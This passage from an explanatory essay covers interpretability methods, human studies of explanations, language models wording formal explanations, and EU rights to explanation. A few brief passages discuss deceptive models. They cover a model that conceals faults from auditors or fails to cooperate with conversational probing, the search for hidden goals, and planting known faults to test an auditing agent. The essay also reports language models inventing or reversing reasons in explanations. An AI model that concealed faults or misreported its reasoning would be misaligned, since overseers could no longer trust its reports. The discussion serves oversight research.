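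A researcher proposes that the network first computes whether the applicant has any "backup", meaning a good history or a guarantor, and then approves everyone with both backup and a sufficient income. The researcher also has to specify where the network represents backup, which here is in h₁ and h₂ together. The values (0, 0) mean no backup, while (1, 0) and (2, 1) both mean backup. Geiger and colleagues call this mapping an *alignment*.

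This account predicts every decision correctly, but that isn't enough, because another network could make the same decisions by a different route. The account also has to predict what happens when someone changes the network's internal activity. It matches exactly if this holds for every change that the alignment covers:

*the network's result after the change, translated into the account's terms = the account's result after the translated change*

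A common change is an *interchange intervention*, in which researchers record some of the network's activations on one input and insert them while it processes another. Ben, another invented applicant, has a sufficient income but no backup, so his h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If a researcher inserts these values into Amina's run, the total falls to 1 and the network refuses her. The account also predicts a refusal, since she now counts as having no backup. Its predictions are correct for all 64 pairings of the eight possible applicants, including each applicant paired with itself.

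Another researcher might say that h₁ alone stands for backup. This account is wrong for 10 of the 64 pairings, which gives it an *interchange intervention accuracy* of 84%. Yet anyone who looked at the applicants who activate h₁ would agree with it, because h₁ is above 0 exactly when an applicant has backup. The error appears when we swap values between applicants. Chloe has a sufficient income and a good history but no guarantor, so her h₁ is 1. If we replace Amina's h₁ with Chloe's and keep Amina's h₂, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the network refuses Amina, although both women have backup.

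Geiger and colleagues use this accuracy to measure how closely an imperfect account matches the network. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers studying large language models aim for an approximate match in practice. Geiger and colleagues also extended the earlier theory to concepts that share units, as features from sparse autoencoders do.

The definition strictly requires an account to be true of the network, and researchers can check this unusually well because they can measure and change every part of a network exactly. But it doesn't limit how complicated the "simple" account may be, so an account with 5,000 variables could match the network perfectly and be no use to anyone. Researchers also have to think of an account before they can test it, and they often start by looking at what activates a unit or feature.

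### Guessing what activates a unit

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people can understand what researchers find inside neural networks. They used a method from *psychophysics*, the branch of psychology that measures human perception.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit in an image classifier and nine that activated it very weakly. They then did forward simulation for that single unit by choosing which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

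The reference images were either real photographs or *feature visualisations*, which are synthetic images that a computer adjusts step by step until they activate the unit strongly. After some practice, each participant answered one question about each of 40 units, plus five easy questions to check that they were paying attention. The researchers tested 767 units from nine classifiers, with about 30 people per unit and more than 1,900 people in total.

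People got about 80% of the answers right for all nine classifiers when they had real photographs as references. Feature visualisations were less helpful for every classifier, even though researchers design them to show what a unit responds to.

The classifiers ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million *parameters*, the values that training adjusts, and had learned from between one million and 400 million images. Zimmermann and colleagues did not find that larger models were easier to read. They had thought they might be, because a model with more units could use a separate one for each concept. None of the newer classifiers was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and some of the newest seemed harder. All nine are small by today's standards and process only images, so the result doesn't show what happens in large language models.

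The 80% figure also overstates how understandable the units are. The two photographs in each question were among the most and least activating of ImageNet's roughly one million images, which made the difference between them as large as possible. For two classifiers, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations it was close to chance. How well people interpreted a unit in the easier test did not reliably predict how well they interpreted it in the harder one.

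An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. If people can't recognise that it activates the unit strongly, they have learned what the unit's most extreme examples look like but little about what it usually does. This is a concern for anyone who names sparse autoencoder features from their strongest examples, although the experiment didn't include such features.

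### A score that predicts people's answers

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaces the human participants with a formula that uses DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images are. Other researchers had adjusted DreamSim to agree with people's judgements.

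For each of the two photographs, the formula takes the average similarity to the strongly activating reference images and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result the photograph's *lead*. Then:

*chance of a right answer = σ(α × (lead of the right photograph − lead of the wrong photograph))*

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and α sets how quickly the probability rises with the difference. If the leads are 0.3 and −0.1 and α is 5, the chance of a right answer is σ(2), or 88%. The average over 20 such questions is the unit's *machine interpretability score*. The researchers fitted only one number in the formula, α, using people's answers for 5% of the tested units.

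The score's correlation with people's accuracy in the earlier experiment was 0.98 for whole classifiers and 0.80 for individual units. About 30 people had judged each unit, so their average was imprecise, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect score would reach a correlation of only 0.82.

They also made predictions before collecting new data, which is a better test. In two classifiers, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, all new to the experiment, and tested 236 people on them. People were most accurate on the high-scoring units and least accurate on the low-scoring ones, and their accuracy was close to what was predicted. Accuracy on randomly chosen units fell in between.

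This score is the kind of validated proxy metric that Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for, and one of the clearest successes in joining formal and human-centred research. Earlier attempts had shown that a computer's own performance was a poor guide to people's. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), people and an image classifier both worked with partly masked images. People's accuracy clearly depended on which explanation method produced the mask, but the classifier's accuracy gave no clear ranking of the methods. The newer score probably works better because it includes a model of how people see. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already simulated participants in a similar way.

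Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the score to examine more than 70 million units in 835 classifiers. They estimated that the same analysis with people would have cost over a billion dollars. Classifiers that recognised images more accurately tended to have less readable units (a correlation of about −0.5). In a first, exploratory test, features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder were not systematically easier to read than the original units.

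They also followed one classifier through 100 rounds of training. Its units were easiest to read after the first round, when it had learned very little, and became gradually harder to read as it got more accurate. The researchers suspect that a network first learns to detect simple things such as colours and shapes, then replaces these detectors with more complex ones. Even before training, the score was above chance, and many units seemed to respond to colour.

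A readable unit may therefore do little to explain how a network recognises a dog. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope developers will train networks to score highly, but training could raise a network's score by keeping simple colour detectors. It might also produce units that DreamSim handles well and people don't. The researchers validated the score on networks that weren't trained to raise it, so they would have to test people again on networks that were. They also validated it on the easy version of the task, which uses the most extreme photographs.

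### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People already had words for most things they could recognise in these experiments, such as colours or fur. But a network that is better than any human at a task may use ideas that nobody has a word for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas in a chess program and teach them to some of the world's best players.

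AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers can read many human chess concepts from its activations. However, human concepts may not cover everything that makes a program strong. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones.

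#### Finding a concept

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, written as a list of weights, one per unit. To measure how strongly the concept is present in a position, they multiply each unit's activation by its weight and add the results.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so its search contains both the line of play it prefers and lines it rejects. If a concept motivates the preferred line, it should be more strongly present there than in a rejected line, at every step:

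*v · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations in the rejected line)*

The dot stands for the weighted sum. The method searches for the direction that meets these conditions with the smallest total weight, ignoring plus and minus signs. This favours directions that use few units.

For example, suppose three units have activations of (4, 2, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 2, 3) in the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give the preferred line a score of 4 and the rejected line a score of 1, so the first unit alone is enough to distinguish them. The second unit doesn't help because its activation is the same in both. Real searches provide many such comparisons, including some with rejected lines that branch off a few moves later, and each comparison rules out more directions. For concepts that a plan is meant to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

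This is a *convex optimisation* problem, which means that a solution that can't be improved by small changes is also the best overall. Computers can solve such problems reliably, and nobody has to label positions or guess in advance what the concept might be.

To find promising positions, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed slightly in strength and kept the positions where the two versions chose different moves as best. To decide which layers to search, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and those from the human games covered 7,857. The researchers concentrated on that layer and another with a similar difference.

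#### Keeping concepts that are useful and new

Most of the directions were useless for teaching, because they applied to a single position or couldn't help a weaker player. Schut and colleagues filtered them by using earlier, weaker versions of AlphaZero as students. For each concept, they collected positions that met the same conditions and chose a student that agreed with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

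The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in human games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty filter uses AlphaZero's own network to compare how humans and AlphaZero play. It might count an idea as new if a grandmaster knows it but rarely uses it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since any complex idea will resemble known ones.

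#### Four grandmasters

The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

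| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

In one puzzle illustrating these concepts, the grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made White's queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Each part of the plan was familiar, but the combination went against what players normally learn. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four afterwards.

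The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Chance would still be unlikely to explain the whole gain, but all the results come from four people, who each saw different concepts.

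The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. After seeing AlphaZero's answers, the grandmasters may have learned only that these puzzles reward strange moves, and then looked for strange moves in the final test. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but argue that players of this strength already look for unusual ideas. The final puzzles could also have been easier. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with four puzzles per concept, the tests could easily have differed in difficulty.

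The researchers had a suitable control for the computer student, which they also trained on random positions. They could have made a similar comparison with the four grandmasters by having each one study AlphaZero's answers for half of their concepts and then take the final test on all of them. If the grandmasters had improved just as much on the concepts they hadn't studied, the gain would have come from practice or from a general preference for strange moves.

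Schut and colleagues fairly call the study a proof of concept. It at least suggests that people can learn from a network's internal activity without a verbal explanation, because examples were the only teaching material. The researchers tried to describe the concepts but warned that their descriptions might miss part of the meaning. That is a problem for anyone who wants a short, readable label for everything a network has learned. The study doesn't show whether less expert people could learn this way, or whether the grandmasters became stronger players.

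### Models that teach their users

Schut and colleagues suggested letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's reply. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposing that a language model teach users about itself in conversation. The model would track what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer explanations, examples and quizzes without waiting for the user to ask the right question. The user would gradually form a better mental model of how it works.

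They call this *agentic interpretability*, and contrast it with *inspective* methods, which examine the network's internals. In one hypothetical example, a chess model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positioning, then sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The model may also need new vocabulary. Hewitt and others have given a language model new words for its own versions of concepts, such as what it treats as a "good" answer, so that people can ask about them.

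This proposal resembles model reconciliation, in which a robot corrects a person's beliefs, but here nobody has to know those beliefs in advance. A language model could ask the person about them, and could detect a misunderstanding from the person's next question. Amina could tell the bank's assistant that she thinks her brother has to stay on as guarantor, and it could correct that one point.

But a language model can say anything, while the robot could only use its own description of the task. Kim and colleagues accept that models often can't correctly explain their own behaviour, just as native speakers can use grammar without being able to explain it. They hope that a user's questions will help both the user and the model work out the reasons. That may work if the user can test each suggestion on the model. If not, a patient and friendly conversation could make a wrong explanation more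 convincing.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that researchers change the network directly, such as by switching off a connection or strengthening a feature, and ask the model to explain what changed. They compare this to surgeons talking to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence that the researchers could see for themselves. This seems the most promising part of the proposal, because researchers could treat the model's answers as hypotheses and test them with interchange interventions.

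Kim and colleagues think inspective methods may be more suitable than conversational ones for high-stakes uses, because a conversation can miss important behaviour and a deceptive model may not cooperate. One of their examples is the search for hidden goals, for which they cite Marks and others' 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. In 2025, they thought that most advanced models did not yet show severe and consistent deception, and that researchers should use this period to develop conversational methods.

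These methods will be hard to evaluate. Explanations vary with what each user says, so a researcher can't easily repeat an experiment or change one part of it. Kim and colleagues suggest a form of forward simulation in which people have a conversation about which answers the model rates highly, then predict how it will rate new ones. Where nobody can look up the right answer, researchers could measure the effect of what people learned, such as a change in a chess player's rating. Other language models could play the user during development, but the final tests would need real people.

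*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November 2026, proposes similar tests for all explanations of a network's internals:

- *Explanation utility* is how much more often people predict the model's behaviour correctly with the explanation than without it.
- *Debugging utility* is how much more often they fix an error in the model.
- *Consistency* is how far different people agree on what the explanation means, after allowing for agreement by chance.

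The usual formula for consistency subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. If two people give the same label to 80% of features and would agree on 50% by chance, their consistency is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Debugging utility is probably the most informative of the three, because fixing a model is a real task and explanations of its internals are meant to help with it. Consistency is the weakest, since people can share a misunderstanding. Both utility measures compare having an explanation with having none, so researchers would also need a placebo group that sees explanations of randomly chosen features.

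### When an AI reads the results

A sparse autoencoder can produce far more features than people can examine, so researchers increasingly use language models to examine them. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a typical procedure. For each method it compares, it samples 100 features and sends the texts that activate them most strongly to the language model GPT-4o. The model describes each feature, identifies what kind of thing triggers it, and scores its interpretability. The method's result is the average of the 100 scores.

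*ScopeSAE* checked GPT-4o's judgements against those of human annotators, which makes the score more credible. But the score is a limited measure of what people understand. GPT-4o describes a feature and rates it in the same reply, so no one has to use the description to predict anything. The average also covers only features that passed a filter for how strongly and how often they are active, not all the features that a method produces.

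*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found another problem in public data for automatic scoring, which contain shortcuts that can raise a score even when the explanation is no better. Suppose, for example, that the texts that activate a feature are usually longer than the texts used for comparison. A scoring program could then tell them apart by length, and even a meaningless explanation would seem to work. The paper warns that this affects anyone who relies on such scores for claims about safety, and proposes four checks to remove or separate out the shortcuts. Scoring a deliberately wrong explanation would be a simple additional check, for the same reason that user studies need placebos.

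A language model can also use the results. In the audit by Guo and colleagues described earlier, a language model took the place of human auditors. As such systems improve, an AI agent could search a network for faults, test its hypotheses and repair what it finds. It could work with thousands of features at once, including ones that no person could name, and wouldn't need short labels, familiar concepts or explanations limited to seven items.

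This weakens one argument for human-readable explanations, which is that people need them to find faults. It strengthens the case for formal tests like those of Geiger and colleagues, because a computer can check whether an account matches a network even if nobody understands the account. If agents do most of the reading, researchers might do better to choose features for their faithfulness than for how easily people can name them.

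People would still need to understand the agent's conclusions to decide whether to use the network. Suppose an agent examines the bank's classifier and reports that a feature for one neighbourhood causes refusals. The bank's staff can have someone switch that feature off and see whether the refused applicants are approved, without reading the other 10,000 features. The report is an explanation that people can check, which Fok and Weld consider essential. It also has to be clear enough that the staff know what to test and why it matters. People would then need far fewer readable explanations, but a mistake in one of them could be more serious, because people will have seen nothing else.

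A report that the agent found nothing wrong is harder to check because there is no feature to switch off. The agent may have missed a fault or, if it is untrustworthy, concealed one. Showing people more features wouldn't help much, since they could read only a tiny share of them. The bank could instead plant known faults in copies of the classifier, such as a hidden penalty for one neighbourhood, and count how many the agent reports.

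## Can a language model put a formal explanation into plain words without losing the guarantee?

Amina is unlikely to want a formula from the bank, and people often misread logical statements even when they are written in English. The bank could instead have a language model turn the result of a formal method into a short letter to her. But a small change in wording can leave the letter making a claim that the method doesn't guarantee.

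### From a proof to a letter

Systems of this kind usually work in three steps:

1. An explanation method examines the classifier and produces scores, a rule or a counterfactual.
2. A language model receives this result with some background, then selects what to mention, puts it in order and words it for a particular reader.
3. The reader may ask follow-up questions. The language model answers from what it already has or runs the explanation method again.

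Suppose step 1 produces Amina's abductive explanation "income and repayment history". In step 2, a language model might write any of these sentences:

| Sentence in the letter | What happens to the guarantee |
|---|---|
| "We approved your loan because your income and repayment history suffice." | It survives. |
| "We approved your loan mainly because of your income." | It is lost, because the classifier refuses some people with the same income. |
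| "We approved your loan because of your income, repayment history and guarantor." | It survives, but Amina may think that her brother has to stay. |
| "You need a good repayment history to get a loan." | A false claim replaces it, because a guarantor would also do. |

Advice on good explanations encourages sentences like the one that mentions only income. *illuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that explains to students why a model predicts they will pass or fail an online course. Its instructions to the language model come from theories of how people explain things, many of which Miller had surveyed. One set of instructions is to prefer causes that are unusual, recent and under the student's control, and another is to leave out whatever the student already knows.

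Selecting only some parts works for a long list of scores, where the writer has to leave something out anyway. But an abductive explanation contains nothing superfluous, so leaving out any part of it breaks the guarantee. The bank can still choose between whole explanations, as long as it lets the language model decide only the order, tone and vocabulary.

### How often the wording goes wrong

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives the most detailed error rates. Five language models each explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes or admission to law school. For each decision, the models received the three features with the largest SHAP scores, the person's data, and typical values for people who had been successful. A different language model then extracted the claims from each explanation, and software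 compared them with the original data. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

| Language model | Feature values correct | Direction of influence correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
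| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Newer models would probably do better, since the more expensive of these five made far fewer mistakes. But small error rates add up. If a model gets each feature's direction right 98.6% of the time and its errors are independent, about 4% of letters that mention three features will contain at least one wrong direction.

Most of the errors in direction (86%) presented a point in someone's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account and two other values that sound bad counted in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described any of the three correctly. This is worrying because an explanation is most useful when a classifier has learned something strange, and a language model that relies on common sense will tend to obscure it.

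Some texts contained invented reasons. In a third of the student cases, the three top features that the language model had to explain all counted towards passing, so none of them supported the unfavourable decision. Two of the models then described strengths as risks, and wrote that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini also changed the facts in some cases, and wrote that employees who had outside job offers had received few.

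Other texts contained causal claims without any basis. GPT-4o mini wrote to some students that poor health could affect their performance, although its instructions included the fact that the classifier had not used health. Even a correct SHAP score measures only a feature's effect on the prediction. It can support telling Amina "your repayment history raised your score", but not "your repayment history makes you a reliable borrower", which is a claim about her rather than about the bank's classifier.

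These mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini correctly stated the direction of the most important feature's effect for 70% of men but only 37% of women. The gap came from experience rather than gender itself. In the classifier, one to five years of experience counted in a person's favour, but the language model described it as counting against them, and more women than men had that much experience.

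All these figures measure agreement with SHAP scores, which themselves carry no guarantee about the decision. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, worked with something closer to an abductive explanation. A student might ask why the software recommends a course in cybersecurity rather than one in computational finance. The software adds the student's preferred course as a requirement, and a solver finds a minimal set of constraints that stop any plan that includes it from being as good as the recommended plan. A language model then puts these constraints into words.

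The language model's texts included more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors when it also received a graph of how the reasons were connected. But the set of reasons is minimal, so a text that omits even one no longer explains why the student's plan fails. *Rule2Text* (2025), in which people rated language models' wordings of logical rules, also reports encouraging accuracy but difficulty with complex rules.

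### Do people understand more, or just agree more?

People generally like these texts. An early example was TalkToModel, which Slack and others published in 2023 and which let people question a classifier in ordinary language. Most participants preferred it to the alternative and performed better with it, according to He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*

Their own study had less encouraging results. 306 people judged ten loan applications each, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. The others could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals, through a dashboard, a scripted chat or a chat run by GPT-4. One version of the scripted chat also addressed the reasons participants had given for their first decision.

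| What people used | Correct decisions | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat about their own reasons | 64% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| Language model | 63% | 11% | 62 minutes |

The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant. But people who chatted with the language model gave up their own right answers significantly more often than people who used the dashboard, and they spent almost twice as long on the study. They didn't report more trust in the AI, so the problem would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone.

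They also scored worst on understanding, which He and colleagues measured by comparing the three features people named as most important with the SHAP ranking. This measure is imperfect because people were naming what had influenced their own decision and could have had good reasons to differ from the AI. The researchers also added the language-model group after registering their plans, and they didn't measure how accurately the language model described the explanations. The harm could therefore have come from the language model's fluency, as the researchers suspect, or from mistakes in its descriptions.

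Swamy and colleagues asked 114 university students to choose between explanations of their supposed results in online courses. Each choice included three of the system's texts and one standard explanation, which was the usual output of an explanation method. The students picked one of the system's texts 89.5% of the time, compared with the 75% expected from picking at random. They also rated the new texts as more useful, at 4.18 out of 5 for one version compared with 3.59 for the standard explanations.

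The study didn't test whether the students understood the model better. The 14% to 21% improvement in performance that it reports is a model's prediction, not a change in any student's performance. The researchers asked students which actions they would choose, altered simulated records to match, and had a model predict the results.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison so far between formal explanations worded by templates and by a language model. In the study, 131 participants planned a family's afternoon, with points for each activity and too little time for all of them. An algorithm computed the minimal sets of activities that could not fit together and the smallest changes that would resolve the conflicts. One group chose questions from a fixed menu and got answers from templates. The other group could type any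 question or pick a suggested one, and a language model worded the answers.

The language-model group scored an average of 20.8 points out of 27, and the template group 20.5. The difference was not significant, but the language-model group found its explanations significantly more helpful. People in that group who asked more questions also scored higher. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that conversation helps those who use it, but more motivated participants may have both asked more questions and tried harder. The researchers did not measure whether the language model's answers stayed correct.

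Some other impressive ratings come from language models rather than people. In *ProfileXAI*, Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025) had a language model fill in a satisfaction questionnaire in the roles of machine-learning engineers, domain experts and non-technical users, with average scores of up to 4.1 out of 5. They call this a simulation and plan to involve people later, so the score of 3.77 from "domain experts" doesn't show how satisfied real experts would be. *ExAI5G* (2026), a paper on detecting intrusions in mobile networks, also used a language model to rate how useful its explanations would be to security professionals.

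### Keeping the words tied to the proof

A fixed template is the safest option. For the loan classifier, it could read, "Anyone with [fact 1] and [fact 2] gets this decision, whatever their other details." Software fills in the gaps directly from the proof, so nothing can get lost. The study of afternoon plans suggests that templates need not worsen people's performance, at least on one task with lay participants.

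A bank could still use a language model to translate people's questions into formal queries. In that study, the researchers found 91 of 100 such translations correct. The system showed people its interpretation of their question before answering, so they could catch a mistake. Some errors were more serious than a misunderstanding, because the system treated a new question as a follow-up and let the language model answer without consulting the algorithm. If Amina asks how a worse repayment history would affect the result, the answer is a new claim about the classifier and needs its own proof.

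A bank that wants more natural letters could let a language model write them and then check the result. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) used this approach to explain faults in industrial sensor readings. Conventional software decided whether the cause was the process, the instrument or corrupted data, and a language model explained the decision. The system then checked the text against six simple rules. For example, the text had to name the cause that the software had chosen, could not assert a different one, and could include only numbers that occurred in the evidence. If the text broke a rule, the operator saw a template instead.

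Of 1,300 texts, 1,296 passed. Klymenko then read 50 of those and judged four unfaithful. All four came from one small model, which had written 20 of the 50. For example, two texts that passed gave the 40 seconds the software had needed to reach its decision as the duration of the fault. They passed because the number was in the evidence. A similar rule at the bank could require every letter to mention income and repayment history and nothing else, but a letter saying "your income decided it, and your repayment history helped a little" would pass.

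Rules like these also can't correct a wrong decision. The software misjudged 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted text for those incidents presented the wrong decision as correct. But letting the language models decide would have been much worse, since the best of them found the cause from the same evidence only 59% of the time, compared with 90% for the software.

Software can check what a text means, not just which words it contains, by translating it back into a formal claim. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, had a language model extract each feature's value, direction and rank from a text about SHAP scores. Ordinary software compared these with the real scores and reported any errors, and a language model then rewrote the text. The best design reduced the number of unfaithful texts from 30 to 3 out of 100. More detailed instructions on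 how to fix the errors didn't help, and adding a language model that criticised the style made some texts less accurate.

The corrections started from the worst of four sets of texts, which left more room for improvement. The same kind of extraction guided the corrections and measured the result, so any errors it missed would have been neither corrected nor counted. It also gave full marks for a feature's value when the text stated none, so replacing a wrong number with "many" counted as a correction.

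With an abductive explanation, a solver could do the final check. It would work like this for Amina's letter:

1. A language model that hasn't seen the original explanation reads the letter and writes down which facts it presents as sufficient.
2. The solver searches for an applicant who shares those facts and whom the classifier refuses. If it finds one, the letter is wrong.
3. The solver drops each fact in turn and searches again. If the rest are still sufficient, the letter contains something superfluous.

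If the letter gives income as the only reason for the approval, step 2 finds an applicant with a sufficient income, a poor history and no guarantor. If the letter lists all three facts, it passes step 2 but fails step 3. The solver is needed only for new claims. When the letter only has to repeat an existing explanation, comparing the two lists of facts is enough.

Step 1 is the weak point. "We approved your loan because of your income and repayment history" could mean that these facts are sufficient for approval, which is true, or that both are necessary, which is false. If the language model interprets the sentence the first way and Amina the second, the letter passes the check but misleads her. Researchers would have to ask people how they interpret such sentences, then allow only wordings that the software interprets the same way.

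Nobody seems to have tested this full procedure on explanations of a classifier. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) comes closest, translating explanations into logic and checking them with a theorem prover. But those explanations are about why one text follows from another, and such an argument can be valid without being the reason for any model's decision. *ExAI5G* uses a cruder check, scoring how similar a text is to the original rule. Such a score could easily miss the difference between "these facts are enough" and "these facts are not enough", which share almost all their words.

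The bank could also show the formal statement to anyone who asks for it. Fouilhé and colleagues' planning software can display its formulas, but they intend this for experts, and there seems to be no study of whether seeing the formulas helps people catch bad wording. Most applicants would probably ignore the formal statement, but it would still be worth including because an adviser or auditor who doubts the letter could check it against the statement.

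### When the language model made the decision

All these checks need a formal explanation to compare the text with. If a language model assesses Amina's application and then explains its own answer, there may be no formal explanation. The letter could look exactly the same, so she would have no way of telling whether it was based on one.

*Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem in the laboratory by training language models to imitate classifiers whose rules the researchers know. One is a decision tree for mortgage applications, so the researchers can check both the model's answer and its explanation against the tree. This is a good way to study self-explanations, but it doesn't show that a language model can correctly explain a judgement that follows no known rule. If the bank wants to give Amina a guarantee, it should leave the decision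 to a classifier that a solver can analyse.

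## What explanation is owed to a person affected by an automated decision?

Amina's bank approved her loan, so little depends on how well it explains its decision to her. People whom an automated system turns down have more at stake. European Union law gives some of them a right to an explanation, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided what such an explanation must contain.

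### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness.

CK asked the company how it had reached its result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight and that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The company disclosed nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided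 that the company had complied. CK went to court again.

The company's information also seemed to be untrue. It suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The Viennese court asked an expert what CK needed. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

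The CJEU, by contrast, held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result in their own case. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand why it went against them.

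The ruling therefore requires both faithfulness and intelligibility, which formal and human-centred researchers usually study separately. It doesn't specify how to test either. It suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result, as summarised in the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025).

Companies can't refuse to give any explanation by citing trade secrets. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that normally denied access in such cases.

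Formal methods could have a practical use in this arrangement, although the CJEU didn't propose it. A regulator with access to the classifier could use a solver to check whether the company's short explanation is true, while the applicant sees only the explanation. In CK's case, even just comparing the explanation with the actual score would have exposed the problem.

### A second right, with an awkward start date

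If a loan officer reads a score and then makes the decision, the GDPR's rule may not apply because the decision isn't fully automated. In an earlier ruling about the German company SCHUFA, the CJEU narrowed this gap by treating a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender relies on it heavily.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further because it also covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies if all of these conditions hold:

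- The organisation based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness. Article 86 excludes the systems under point 2, which concerns critical infrastructure.
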